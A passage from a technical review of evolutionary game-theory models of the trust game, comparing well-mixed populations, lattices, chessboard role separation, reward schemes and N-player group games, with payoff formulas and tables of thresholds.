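The Fermi rule is a more serious reason to treat the calculation as approximate. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that the probability of copying is proportional to the payoff gap only if selection is weak. If selection is very strong, only the order of the payoffs matters. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010) stress in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* that the replicator equation is not the large-population limit of every copying rule, and the Fermi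 rule yields it only when selection is weak.

If every player earned exactly the average for its strategy, then at K = 0.1, x = 1 and r = 0.5, betrayal would keep spreading at nearly full speed while trust was disappearing, and only a few per cent of the players would still be trustworthy at the end. The random roles prevent this. At the start of a run, a player who betrays earns on average 1.5 more over four games than an otherwise identical player who returns. But luck makes the difference between their totals vary from one comparison to the next, with a standard deviation between 2 and 3. A small average lead therefore raises the chance of being copied only a little, much as in the replicator equation. The equation correctly predicts how the remaining trustworthiness depends on r and roughly how much remains, but its agreement to within two percentage points at r = 0.5 is probably partly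 coincidence.

### Drift after the last trusting player

When trust has gone, a simulation still has most of its 10,000 full steps to run, with only neutral drift at work. (Selection stops in the group version of the game too: in the equations of Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki (2018), in *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics*, nothing changes once no investors remain.)

During this drift the simulation is nearly identical to the voter model, a simple model of how opinions spread. At each step, a random individual adopts the opinion of a random neighbour, and no opinion has an advantage. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, shows that if everyone has the same number of neighbours, the share of each opinion stays constant on average, although it fluctuates in any single run. The fluctuations end only when one opinion has taken over. A state that a population can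 enter but never leave is called absorbing. Populations of only NB players and of only NR players are both absorbing.

If a strategy's average share across runs can't change, and every run ends with that share at either 0% or 100%, the proportion of runs that end at 100% must equal its share when the drift began. Traulsen and Hauert give the same chance of winning, i/N, for a strategy that i of N players hold.

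Redner also gives the average time until one side wins, in a well-mixed population where q is the starting share of one side:

$$T = -N\left[(1-q)\ln(1-q) + q\ln q\right]$$

With 500 players and q = 0.15, this is about 210 full steps. Players in the trust simulation copy an equal earner only half the time, so they need about twice as long, or 420 steps. After 10,000 steps, nearly every well-mixed run has ended with a single strategy.

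The reported 15% is therefore an average over runs, not the make-up of a typical population. Everyone ended up trustworthy in about 750 of the 5,000 runs, and nobody did in about 4,250. Almost no run ended with a stable mixture of 15% NR and 85% NB.

Drift takes longer on a square lattice, where the time grows roughly as N ln N, according to Redner and *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models. This fits the few lattice runs in which NR and NB both lasted. Unfinished runs do not distort the average, because drift does not change the expected share. On much larger lattices, hardly any runs would be finished. The smaller of the two main lattices that Wang and colleagues used has 45,000 trustees, so N ln N is about 480,000. They ran it for 10,000 steps. Where trust has died, they leave the share of trustworthy trustees out of their graphs because it has not settled.

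Neutral copying also produces clusters on a lattice, because neighbours copy neighbours. Redner adds that these clusters, unlike droplets of liquid, have no surface tension to hold them together or smooth their edges. In the late snapshots of Kumar and colleagues, the trustworthy players in the clusters earn nothing from each other. Spatial reciprocity therefore doesn't explain the clusters in the snapshots, although they look like its result, and random copying would produce much the same picture.

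On random and scale-free networks, a strategy's chance of winning can depend on how many neighbours its holders have. Redner's extreme example is a star, in which one central player is linked to all the others and they have no other links. If each player adopts the opinion of a random neighbour, the central player's opinion wins half of the time against everyone else's. If players impose their own opinion on a random neighbour, *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) puts that chance on the order of 1/N², where N is the number of players. Kumar and colleagues specify that the two players must be linked, but not which of them the simulation draws first. This probably matters little for their averages, because the effects of having more or fewer neighbours cancel out over many runs as long as well-connected players are about as likely as others to be trustworthy when trust dies.

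### What a difference of 5% means

The extra 5% of NR players on the lattices reflects NR winning more runs, not a typical population containing a few more trustworthy players. If the 5% means percentage points, NR won about 20% of the runs there instead of 15%.

Whether chance could explain the gap depends on whether the 5% means percentage points or a relative difference. With 5,000 runs, each average has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points, assuming that Kumar and colleagues ran each lattice as often as the well-mixed population. A gap of five points is more than six times that, so it would be real. If the difference is relative, the share was 15.75% on the lattice and 15% in the well-mixed population, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

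Even a real gap of five percentage points would be weak evidence that lattices favour trustworthiness. Drift doesn't change the expected share of trustworthy players, so the difference must have arisen in the short period before trust died. Trustworthy players may have done slightly better on the lattice because more of their neighbours trusted them. Or trust may have died sooner, leaving less time for selection against trustworthiness. In the replicator equation, reducing the total amount of trust over the run by about a fifth would be enough to leave 20% of players trustworthy instead of 15%. Telling these explanations apart would require recording how many players trust at each step until trust is gone, and how many are trustworthy when the last trusting player disappears. The final averages reflect only the second of these numbers, with noise added by drift.

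## The view that a lattice is enough when trustors and trustees are separate

Trust survived when Wang and colleagues separated trustors from trustees completely, placing the two roles on alternating squares of their chessboard. It did so only if trustors invested a large share of their endowment and trustworthy trustees returned somewhat more than the trustor had sent, but not too much more. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that networks do little for trust because the trust game is asymmetric. If so, complete separation should make trust less likely to survive.

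With u = 3, this means a return r between 1/3 and about 4/9, so the two groups disagree over a narrower range than it seems. Kumar and colleagues followed their lattices over time at r = 0.5, where trust dies out on the chessboard too. Only two of the 20 returns on their grid fall between 1/3 and 4/9, and there the results conflict, because Kumar and colleagues found no lasting trust at any investment.

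### Where trust survives on the chessboard

Players on the chessboard average their payoffs over four partners in the other role and copy their diagonal neighbours, with K = 0.1. Wang and colleagues found only two outcomes. Either both strategies persist in each role, or the trusting trustors die out and the trustees' strategies drift. They call the first outcome the emergence of trust, but about half of the trustors trust at the start of every run. The simulations therefore show that trust can persist, but not how it could arise from nothing.

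Trust persists when x is large and r is moderate, and a larger u widens the range of r. The lower edge of the range is r = 1/u for u = 3, 6 and 12. Wang and colleagues present r > 1/u as an empirical rule, but part of it follows from the payoffs, since below 1/u trusting loses money even with four trustworthy trustees. The simulations show that trust can persist as soon as trusting becomes profitable, but r > 1/u is not sufficient, since trust dies out again when r is too high.

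Trust is most common not far above the lower edge:

| u | Break-even return, 1/u | Return with the most trust | What a trustor with four trustworthy trustees earns there (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.105 | 1.26 |

At u = 3, trust is most common where trusting earns a trustor at most 8% more than the 1 it would earn by being cautious. Each trustworthy trustee there keeps 1.92 of the 3 it receives. The share of trusting trustors jumps from zero as r rises past 1/u and shrinks gradually back to zero at the upper edge. The share of trustworthy trustees is highest when r is close to 1/u and declines as r increases.

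Wang and colleagues say that their results support field observations. The best return for u = 3 is close to the 37% that trustees returned on average in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, but this is weak evidence for the model because the experimental average includes people who returned nothing, whereas r is what a trustworthy trustee returns.

Wang and colleagues found that increasing the investment x raises both trust and trustworthiness, with little further change once x is fairly large. They attribute this to the larger returns, but x also sets the strength of selection. A cautious trustor always earns 1, a trusting one with j trustworthy trustees earns 1 + x(jur/4 − 1), and everything a trustee earns is proportional to x. Every payoff difference between two players in the same role is therefore proportional to x. The Fermi rule divides that difference by the noise K, so only x/K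 matters, and halving the investment has the same effect as doubling the noise. When trust dies out at small x, it is because copying has become too random.

By contrast, trust survived only at small investments on the scale-free network of Kumar and colleagues, probably because hubs could then absorb the losses from trusting. On the chessboard, every player has the same number of partners, so trusting has to be profitable in itself.

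### How trust regains lost ground

To see why trust persists, Wang and colleagues watched single runs on lattices with 50 players on a side, at u = 3 and x = 1. They started from four blocks, as in most of their runs, and compared what happened at the borders for r = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

At every return, untrustworthy trustees replaced trustworthy ones where trustors trusted, and cautious trustors replaced trusting ones where trustees were untrustworthy. Together, these changes turn a region of trust into one with neither trust nor trustworthiness, as in a well-mixed population.

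At r = 0.2, a trustor gets back only 0.6 for the 1 it sends to a trustworthy trustee, so cautious trustors take over even among trustworthy trustees. At r = 0.6, the trustor gets back 1.8, and trusting trustors spread wherever the trustees are trustworthy. But trustees who return 60% keep only 1.2 out of 3, and they disappear faster than trust can spread. At r = 0.4, the trustor gets back 1.2 and the trustee keeps 1.8, and all four strategies survive.

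Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with only two blocks, one of trusting trustors and trustworthy trustees and the other of cautious trustors and untrustworthy trustees. At r = 0.4, the trusting block expanded in two steps.

1. A trustworthy trustee near the border receives money from the trusting trustors around it. An untrustworthy trustee across the border has mostly cautious trustors around it and receives little or nothing, so it copies its richer neighbour. It is now trustworthy, although the trustors next to it are still cautious.
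2. A cautious trustor in the newly trustworthy area earns 1. The trusting trustors behind it earn more, because their trustees return the money. The cautious trustor copies one of them and starts to trust.

(Wang and colleagues label the middle stage of this sequence as trusting trustors with untrustworthy trustees. Their description, followed here, has cautious trustors with trustworthy trustees.)

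The payoffs at r = 0.4 show why trustworthiness has to spread first. A trusting trustor at the border with three trustworthy trustees earns 0.9 on average, which is less than a cautious trustor earns. When its fourth trustee becomes trustworthy, its average rises to 1.2, and the chance that a cautious trustor who compares itself with this player will copy it rises from 27% to 88%.

Wang and colleagues call the mechanism inter-role spatial reciprocity. In the donation game, cooperators benefit from having other cooperators nearby. On the chessboard, trusting trustors and trustworthy trustees benefit from each other, and neighbours in a player's own role only provide strategies to copy.

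The two-step invasion completes a cycle. Betrayal spreads where there is trust, and caution spreads where there is betrayal. Trustworthiness then spreads from the edge of a trusting patch into a cautious area, and trust follows. In a well-mixed population, the cycle stops at caution. On the lattice it can continue, because trustees near a surviving patch of trust still have different earnings from trustees elsewhere.

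Trust can evolve without the large starting blocks, which serve to make the process easy to see. Wang and colleagues placed the strategies at random in a run at r = 0.4 on a lattice with 600 players on a side. Trust and trustworthiness first declined, then recovered and fluctuated around a steady level. Zhang and colleagues used random starts on lattices with 300 players on a side and found trust in the same range of returns.

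The early decline may be why smaller simulations fail. A few trusting clusters may survive it among 360,000 players, but none among the 1,600 in Kumar and colleagues' snapshots.

### What the payoffs of neighbours explain

The upper limit on r is harder to explain than the lower one. A trustworthy trustee with n trusting trustors among its four neighbours earns n(1 − r)ux/4, and an untrustworthy one with m earns mux/4. The trustworthy trustee therefore earns more if

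$$n(1-r) > m$$

whatever the values of u and x. If n and m are equal, it always earns less, so it needs to have more trusting neighbours than the trustee it competes with.

The geometry of the chessboard limits how many more it can have. Two trustees on diagonally adjacent squares always share two of their four trustors, so n and m never differ by more than two. Only a few cases remain in which the trustworthy trustee can come out ahead:

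| Trusting neighbours of the trustworthy trustee (n) | Trusting neighbours of the untrustworthy trustee (m) | Trustworthy trustee earns more if |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | r < 1/4 |
| 3 | 2 | r < 1/3 |
| 4 | 2 | r < 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | r < 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | r < 2/3 |
| 1 or 2 | 0 | r < 1 |

When r rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the trustworthy trustee loses its lead in two cases, four against two and two against one. With three against one, it still leads by 0.9 to 0.75 when u = 3 and x = 1, down from 1.35 to 0.75 at r = 0.4. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they write that trustworthy trustees are unable to begin the invasion at r = 0.6.

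Wang and colleagues also argue that betrayal spreads faster through trusting areas when r is higher. At K = 0.1, a higher r can make little difference where everyone trusts. A trustee with four trusting neighbours earns 1.2 more by betraying at r = 0.4 and 1.8 more at r = 0.6. At either value of r, a trustworthy neighbour that also has four trusting trustors copies the betrayer more than 99.99% of the time.

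Zhang and colleagues explain the upper limit by comparing the trustor's payoffs. With u = 3 and x = 1, a trusting trustor with three trustworthy trustees and one untrustworthy one earns 9r/4 on average. If r is above 4/9, this is more than the 1 that a cautious trustor earns.

When r is below 4/9, one untrustworthy trustee among a trustor's four neighbours makes trusting a losing strategy. The trustor then tends to copy a neighbour that doesn't trust, and the untrustworthy trustee loses that income. Above 4/9, trusting still pays with one untrustworthy trustee, so the trustor continues. The untrustworthy trustee earns 3r more than a trustworthy one from every trustor that trusts it, and nearby trustees copy it until none of the trustor's four neighbours returns anything. Only then does the trustor stop trusting. On this account, trust survives because trustors stop trusting quickly, before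 untrustworthiness can spread far.

This fits the simulations at u = 3, where Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary trusting trustors disappear at r = 4/9, but not those at larger u. A trustor with three trustworthy trustees out of four beats a cautious one whenever 3ur/4 is above 1, which means r > 0.22 for u = 6 and r > 0.11 for u = 12. Wang and colleagues found lasting trust above both thresholds, at r = 0.25 with u = 6 and at r = 0.15 with u = 12, so trust can survive even when trustors tolerate one untrustworthy trustee.

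The Fermi rule also gives no reason to expect a sharp limit at 4/9. As r increases from 0.44 to 0.45, the probability that a cautious trustor copies a trusting one with three trustworthy trustees rises only from 48% to 53%. The close match between the threshold and the end of trust at u = 3 may therefore be partly a coincidence.

Only the product ur matters in the well-mixed equations, but on the lattice u and r matter separately. For example, ur is 1.8 both when u = 3 and r = 0.6 and when u = 12 and r = 0.15, but trust dies out in the first setting and survives in the second. Trustors earn the same in both, but a trustworthy trustee keeps 40% of the money in the first and 85% in the second. At r = 0.15 the trustworthy trustee wins every comparison in the table, while at r = 0.6 it wins only when it has three trusting neighbours and the other trustee has one, or when the other trustee has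 none.

Even so, a comparison between two neighbours shows only who earns more in particular surroundings. How often those surroundings occur depends on the shape of the clusters, which changes throughout the run. A strategy can win most kinds of comparison and still die out if the kinds it loses occur more often.

### Paying trustees to be trustworthy

Zhang and colleagues asked whether trustors could make trust survive at higher returns by rewarding trustworthiness. They kept the chessboard, with u = 3 and x = 1, and added a third kind of trustor, who sends the money and spends a further amount γ on a reward. A trustee who returns money to this trustor receives β on top of what it keeps. If the trustee betrays the trustor, the trustor loses γ as well as its investment. They set β much larger than γ, since even a word of encouragement can be worth a lot to someone in difficulty.

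A trustee facing a rewarding trustor earns 3(1 − r) + β by returning and 3 by betraying, so returning earns more if β > 3r. The trustor does better by rewarding a trustworthy trustee than by keeping its money if 3r − γ > 1. When both conditions hold, trust can survive well above r = 4/9.

However, larger rewards do not always increase trust. At r = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, with a reward of 2, every trustor ended up paying rewards and every trustee ended up returning money. With a reward of 6, all trustors still trusted, but many no longer paid rewards and only about 63% of trustees were trustworthy. With rewards above 6, cautious trustors reappeared and trust declined.

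The problem is free-riding among the trustors. Only some trustors pay rewards, but all trustors benefit from having trustworthy trustees nearby. A trustor who trusts without paying a reward saves γ and does better than a rewarding trustor in the same surroundings. As these trustors spread, trustees have less reason to return money, betrayal increases, and some trustors stop trusting altogether.

Cheaper rewards can make free-riding worse in the long run. At r = 0.5, a trustor can profitably pay a reward only if its cost, γ, is below 0.5, and rewarding was most common when γ was close to this limit. Zhang and colleagues explain that when rewards are expensive, trustors quickly switch to trusting without paying, and their trustees quickly switch to betrayal. The trustors who don't pay then become cautious, so the rewarding trustors compete mostly with cautious ones, whom they can beat.

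A very large reward therefore produces less trust than a moderate one. It still produces more trust than no reward in this example, since trust dies out without rewards at r = 0.6.

### Whether the lattice or the separate roles make the difference

Separate roles are not enough to sustain trust without a lattice. Trust disappears in Wang and colleagues' equations for a well-mixed population, and Galamba's Lisbon master's thesis, *Engineering Trust in Complex Networks*, confirmed this in finite populations. With 500 trustors and 500 trustees, each playing everyone in the other role, both trust and trustworthiness collapsed. They also collapsed when 500 players took both roles but copied the strategy for each role separately.

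The lattice is necessary for trust in Wang and colleagues' model, but it is less clear that separate roles are necessary too. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Kumar and colleagues' result to role separation, but the two models also differ in whom a player copies, how much luck affects the payoffs and probably the size of the lattice.

Some of these differences come from separating the roles. A trustor plays only with trustees, so it has to learn from players it does not play with. Its payoff also no longer depends on how often it happened to draw the trustor's role. In Kumar and colleagues' model, that luck hides small differences between strategies.

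Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, studied cooperation in the donation game on the chessboard that Wang and colleagues later adopted. They cite earlier findings that cooperation does best when players copy the same neighbours they play with. If this carries over to trust, the chessboard should make it harder for trust to survive, because players there copy different neighbours from the ones they play with.

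Copying non-partners instead of partners may make little difference. On an ordinary square lattice at K = 0.1, where players copy their partners, Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators survive only if the cost of cooperating is below 2.11% of the benefit. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species* (Hauert and Szabó, 2024) reports a limit of 2.28% for two lattices, one above the other. Each player plays with the player directly opposite and that player's four neighbours, but copies only the four neighbours on its own lattice. The two limits are so close that copying non-partners is unlikely to let trust survive on the chessboard. The comparison is imperfect, because players in the two-lattice model have five partners instead of four, and because trust may respond differently from cooperation.

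Results from the two-lattice model also suggest caution about short simulations. When the cost of cooperating was below about 0.2% of the benefit, cooperation became common on one lattice and rare on the other, although both populations played the same game. At even lower costs, bursts of defection grew, typically until one lattice held only cooperators and the other only defectors. Some of these changes were slow, and Hauert and Szabó ran their simulations for millions of steps near the transitions.

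Wang and colleagues stopped their simulations after 10,000 steps, so they could have missed a slow change of this kind. Zhang and colleagues ran ten simulations for 100,000 steps at r = 0.6, β = 6 and γ = 0.1, and the results agreed closely throughout. This supports the idea that coexistence on the chessboard can last, but those simulations included rewards.

These results make the asymmetry that Kumar and colleagues blame look less important, since trust survives in the model that separates the roles more strictly. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* (2015) offers similar evidence from a donation game in which the cost and benefit of cooperating vary from place to place on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Cooperation spreads under the same condition as in the symmetric game with the average cost and benefit. However, the simulations used very weak selection, and all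 players chose between the same two strategies, so the result does not directly cover trustors and trustees.

The simplest way to find out what separating the roles contributes would be to start from Kumar and colleagues' square lattice and change one feature at a time. In one version, players could keep both roles but copy trustor and trustee strategies separately. In another, they could copy both strategies together, but from their diagonal neighbours. If trust survived between r = 1/3 and r = 4/9 in either version, separate roles would not be necessary.

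### Other networks with fixed roles

Wang and colleagues note that their method works only with four neighbours, because with eight each player would also play with its diagonal neighbours, who have the same role. But the idea extends to the hexagonal lattice, which can also be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. Each player would have three partners and could copy the six players of its own colour two steps away. Running the game there would test whether trust depends on having exactly four partners.

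A random network can also separate the two roles if it links trustors only to trustees and players copy others with whom they share a partner. Trust might fare differently there, because two trustees who share one trustor would rarely share a second, whereas on the chessboard they always share two. If each player has four partners, a trustworthy trustee could have four trusting neighbours and its untrustworthy competitor only one, and the trustworthy trustee would then earn more for any r below 3/4. But trusting players would find it harder to form compact clusters. Wang and colleagues mention networks with several layers as another way to separate the roles, but tested only the square lattice.

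The closest study on other networks is *Evolution of trust in the sharing economy* by Chiong, Dhakal and colleagues (2022). It models platforms on which each person is always either a provider or a consumer of a service, and each can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. It compares five starting mixes of these types on several kinds of network.

Trust declined steadily as the reward for trustworthy behaviour shrank, and at a critical point untrustworthy players replaced trustworthy ones as the majority. If many providers started out trustworthy, trustworthiness persisted even when the reward was quite low. The average number of neighbours also had an important effect on the level of trustworthiness, so Wang and colleagues' results for four neighbours may not hold for other numbers.

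However, the game that Chiong and colleagues used differs slightly from the trust game, because consumers as well as providers can be untrustworthy and the payoffs include a reward for being trustworthy. In the trust game, a higher r costs the trustworthy trustee money, which is why trust on the chessboard is most common at a moderate return. A reward for trustworthy players has no such drawback, so it makes sense that a larger reward always led to more trust. The study shows that the network matters when roles are fixed, but it doesn't show whether trust could survive without the reward.

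Galamba studied scale-free networks with 500 players and an average of four neighbours. In most of the simulations, players took both roles but copied the strategy for each role separately, which Kumar and colleagues' model did not allow. Galamba also gave trustees a reputation, so that even a cautious trustor sent some money to a trustworthy trustee. With reputation but no network, 22% of players trusted and 65% were trustworthy on average. Adding the scale-free network raised trust to 50% but lowered trustworthiness to 46%.

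In another set of simulations, Galamba made a player's role in each game depend on how many neighbours it had. Trustworthiness was higher when the better-connected player was usually the trustor. With a large multiplication factor, trust was higher too, but with a small one, trust was higher when the better-connected player was usually the trustee.

These results are hard to compare with those from the chessboard. Players summed their payoffs, which favours hubs, and returning money created wealth instead of only moving it, because a return that cost the trustee 2 gave the trustor 3. Galamba also included reputation in every network simulation, so we can't tell how much trust the network would have sustained without it.

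## The view that networks help when trust is played in groups

Many trustors often depend on the same few trustees, for example when savers share a bank or several firms place a joint order with several suppliers. In simulations of such groups, trust survives on lattices and scale-free networks far more readily than in the pairwise game of Kumar and colleagues. But the group models also use different payoffs, and that difference probably matters more than the groups do. In the classic game, a trustee who returns money only moves it to the trustor, while in the group games returning it also increases the players' total payoff.

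### A group game with three strategies

The group game comes from Abbass and colleagues, who let each player be an investor, a trustworthy trustee or an untrustworthy trustee. Every investor pays in 1, and the trustees in the group split the money equally. For each unit received, a trustworthy trustee sends R back to the investors and keeps another R. An untrustworthy trustee sends nothing back and keeps (1 + t)R, where t lies between 0 and 1 and measures the temptation to betray. A group with I investors, T trustworthy trustees and U untrustworthy ones has these payoffs:

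| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Investor | R × T/(T + U) − 1 |
| Trustworthy trustee | R × I/(T + U) |
| Untrustworthy trustee | (1 + t) × R × I/(T + U) |

In classic-game terms, a trustworthy trustee turns each unit into u = 2R and returns half, so R corresponds to ur. Simulations of this game usually set R at 6. An investor whose trustees are all trustworthy then gets back six times the investment, whereas a trustor in the classic game with u = 3 gets back at most three times the investment.

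Even so, investment collapses in a well-mixed population, much as in the classic game. Betrayal spreads among the trustees as long as anyone invests. Once fewer than 1/R of the trustees are trustworthy (one in six when R = 6), investing loses money and the investors die out.

Abbass and colleagues report this collapse for every starting mix that includes untrustworthy trustees, even one made up almost entirely of investors. When nearly everyone starts as an investor, the few trustees receive so much money that investors quickly become trustees too. Most become trustworthy at first, because there are hardly any untrustworthy trustees to copy, but untrustworthy trustees later take over. A population that starts with no untrustworthy trustees avoids the collapse. At R = 6, it settles at about 45% investors and 55% trustworthy trustees, and everyone earns 5.

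According to later papers, a single untrustworthy player is therefore enough to end investment. This is not quite certain in a finite population, because a lone untrustworthy trustee might copy a richer investor before anyone copies the trustee.

### Networks and copying rules

Networks change this result. Chica Serrano, Chiong and colleagues (2018) ran the game on lattices, random graphs and scale-free networks in *A Networked N-player Trust Game and its Evolutionary Dynamics*. They found that trust could do well even when many players started out untrustworthy. When the temptation to be untrustworthy was low, or almost nobody started out untrustworthy, dense networks in which players had similar numbers of neighbours produced the most trust. When the game was harder, sparse networks with unequal numbers of neighbours produced more trust.

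In the 2018 model, each player picked one neighbour and, if that neighbour had a higher payoff, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. *Effects of update rules on networked N-player trust game dynamics* (Chica, Chiong and colleagues, 2019) compared this rule, proportional imitation, with three others. The 14,400 players were placed on either a 120 × 120 square lattice or a scale-free network with four neighbours on average. Each player took part in one group centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour, and added up the payoffs. The researchers kept R at 6, set t at 0.11, 0.33 or 0.66, and ran every setting 100 times for 5,000 steps.

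At the highest temptation, the outcome on the lattice depended on the copying rule:

| Copying rule | Lattice, t = 0.66 | Scale-free network, t = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best-earning neighbour if it is richer | Untrustworthy trustees disappear | Trust fails |
| The same, but copy a random neighbour 10% of the time | Untrustworthy trustees disappear | Trust fails |
| Copy any neighbour, with a chance proportional to its payoff | Trust fails | Trust fails, no wealth |
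| Proportional imitation | Untrustworthy trustees partly dominate | Trust fails, no wealth |

In the preprint of the same title, Chica, Chiong and colleagues (2017) also show results for all four rules on a smaller lattice of 1,024 players. At t = 0.66, untrustworthy trustees took over that lattice completely under a rule much like the third one. At t = 0.11 the ranking of the rules changed, and on the scale-free network the third rule produced the most wealth, though from a narrower range of starting mixes than the other rules.

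The lattice therefore doesn't sustain trust under every rule, even with a sixfold return. Under the two rules that do sustain it at high temptation, a player sees all its neighbours and nearly always copies the richest. A player on the edge of a prosperous cluster then joins it at once, whereas under proportional imitation it might look at a poor neighbour, or at a rich one and still not copy it.

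The two studies had conflicting results for hard games. Chica Serrano and colleagues found that unequal networks helped most in these games, but in the 2019 simulations the lattice produced more wealth than the scale-free network, especially at high temptation. *To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (Lim and Masuda, 2024) reports that the 2018 model counted only a player's payoff from the group centred on that player, while the 2019 model added up the payoffs from all the player's groups. This difference may not explain the conflicting results, since adding up payoffs usually favours hubs.

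Chica and colleagues judge the rules mainly by the population's total wealth, which is not a very good measure of trustworthiness. At R = 6, an investment creates a net gain of 11 if the trustee is trustworthy. If the trustee is untrustworthy, the net gain is still 5.66 when the temptation t is 0.11, and 8.96 when t is 0.66. Total wealth therefore depends largely on how many players invest, particularly when the temptation is high.

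The starting mix also matters. At t = 0.33, proportional imitation mostly failed to sustain trust from two of the four mixes that Chica and colleagues examined in detail. One had 25% investors, 10% trustworthy trustees and 65% untrustworthy ones, and the other had 50%, 5% and 45%. Only 13% and 10% of the trustees in these mixes were trustworthy, less than the one in six that investors need to break even at R = 6. In the other two mixes, 36% and 56% of the trustees were trustworthy. So under this rule, the lattice seems to preserve trust only if investing is profitable at the start.

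### Trustees who turn into investors

The main objection to the three-strategy game is that players can change role by copying, so a role can become attractive just because few players hold it. Take a group of five with R = 6 and no untrustworthy trustees. If there is one investor, it earns 5 and the four trustees earn 1.5 each, so trustees have a reason to become investors. If there are four investors, they still earn 5 each, but the single trustee earns 24, so investors have a reason to become trustees. The number of investors can therefore recover because trustees have too few investors to earn from, rather than because cautious investors have learned that trusting is profitable.

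Every investor in this game invests, so a player can stop trusting only by becoming a trustee. The share of investors in the population therefore reflects both how many players are in a position to trust and how many of those do so, which the classic game keeps separate.

When players in the simulations copied their best-earning neighbour, the lattice ended up alternating between two states, with players switching from investor to trustworthy trustee and back every two steps. All players updated at the same time, so many moved into the scarcer role at once and made the other one scarce. People rarely switch between saver and banker that quickly, so this pattern looks more like a product of the model than a way trust could last.

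Fixing the roles would remove the problem. Lim and Masuda had earlier studied a group game with fixed roles, in which investors may decline to invest, and found that investors in well-mixed populations end up not investing. But they note that nobody had proposed a network version of this game. For groups on networks, they instead removed the problem by giving every player both roles.

### Groups in which everyone takes both roles

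Lim and Masuda were thinking of situations such as a firm belonging to both a buying consortium and an alliance of sellers. Each player has one of the four strategies TR, TB, NR and NB, as in the model of Kumar and colleagues, and copies both halves of a strategy together. A group consists of a player and its neighbours. A fixed number of its members, drawn at random, act as investors and the rest act as trustees.

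With one investor and one trustee, the payoffs are as follows, with the investor's payoff first:

| | Trustee returns | Trustee betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Investor trusts | g, g | −1, 1 |
| Investor does not trust | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Here g, which Lim and Masuda call the productivity of trusting and trustworthy behaviour, lies between 0 and 1, and they assume it is above 1/2. In larger groups, the trustees split the investments equally, and the trustworthy ones share the proceeds with the investors who trusted. In the simplest version, which Lim and Masuda call linear, every investment adds the same amount.

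Trust dies out in a well-mixed population, whatever the value of g. Investors profit only if more than 1/(1 + g) of the trustees are trustworthy (56% at g = 0.8), and betrayal pushes the share below that.

Lim and Masuda's network simulations used 1,024 players on either a 32 × 32 square lattice or scale-free networks with an average of almost exactly four neighbours. Players copied strategies by the Fermi rule with a selection strength of 10, equivalent to K = 0.1. The four strategies started in equal numbers, placed at random, and g ranged from 0.55 to 1. Lim and Masuda ran each setting 50 times for 5,000 full steps.

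On the lattice, TR players spread once g was high enough, even with linear payoffs. Lim and Masuda write that in this game "population structure alone promotes prosocial behaviours". The pattern also held when only one player in 64 started as TR, and on lattices with as few as 64 players.

These results bear on two explanations of why Kumar and colleagues found no trust. The first is that trust needs separate trustors and trustees, as on the chessboard of Wang and colleagues. In Lim and Masuda's model, every player takes both roles and copies both halves of a strategy together, and trust still spreads, so separate roles are not always necessary. The second is that small lattices lose their trusting clusters too early. Lim and Masuda's main lattice was smaller than the one in Kumar and colleagues' snapshots, so small size alone does not prevent trust from spreading, at least with these payoffs.

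### The threshold at a straight border

To see where the threshold comes from, Lim and Masuda imagined an infinite square lattice with TR players on one side of a straight border and NB players on the other. Only players next to the border can change strategy. If a TR player there earns more than the NB player it faces, the trusting side is likely to advance.

Every player belongs to five groups of five. Suppose that each group has one investor and four trustees. A TR player is the investor one time in five and a trustee four times in five. In a group with m TR players, including itself, and 5 − m NB players, it earns on average

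$$\frac{1}{5}\left[\frac{(m-1)(1+2g)}{4}-1\right]$$

An NB player never invests. In a group with m TR players, it earns m/20, because each TR player adds a one-in-four chance that the investor is trusting, in which case the NB player gets a quarter of the investment.

The TR player at the border belongs to these five groups:

- its own group and those of its two neighbours along the border, each with four TR players and one NB player
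- the group of the neighbour behind it, with five TR players
- the group of the NB player across the border, with one TR player and four NB players

Adding up the five payoffs gives (26g − 7)/20. The groups of the NB player are the mirror image, with one TR player in three of them, none in the fourth and four in the fifth, so it earns 7/20. The TR player therefore earns more if

$$g > \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54$$

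At g = 0.8, the TR player earns 0.69 and the NB player earns 0.35. With these payoffs and K = 0.1, an NB player that compares itself with the TR player copies it 97% of the time.

The threshold is too low. Every value of g in the simulations was above 7/13, so the border calculation predicts that trust would spread at all of them. But with one investor per group, Lim and Masuda found that TR succeeded over a wider range of g on scale-free networks than on the lattice, so it must have failed on the lattice at some of these values.

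The likely reason is that the calculation leaves out TB players, who trust but betray. At g = 0.8 and with one investor per group, a lone TB player in the middle of a large TR area earns 1.8 in total, while each of its four neighbours earns 1.42. Betrayal can therefore start deep inside a trusting cluster. The advantage doesn't last, because TB players surrounded by other TB players lose as investors what they gain as trustees and earn 0 in total. NB players can then replace them, and TR players can replace the NB players. This resembles the cycle on the chessboard, and trust survives only if it spreads back as fast as it is lost.

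### When investments reinforce each other

Lim and Masuda also let the value of an investment depend on how many others invest. The first investment in a group is worth 1, the second w, the third w², and so on. Each further investment adds less than the one before if w is below 1, and more if w is above 1, as when a project needs many backers to succeed. In a well-mixed population, trust dies out for every w.

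On the lattice, a higher w helps trust. TR players at the border mostly belong to groups with several other TR players, while NB players mostly belong to groups with only one, so a bonus for joint investment goes mainly to the trusting side. Lim and Masuda's formulas for the straight border give these thresholds for g:

| Investors per group of five | w = 0.2 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
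| 2 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
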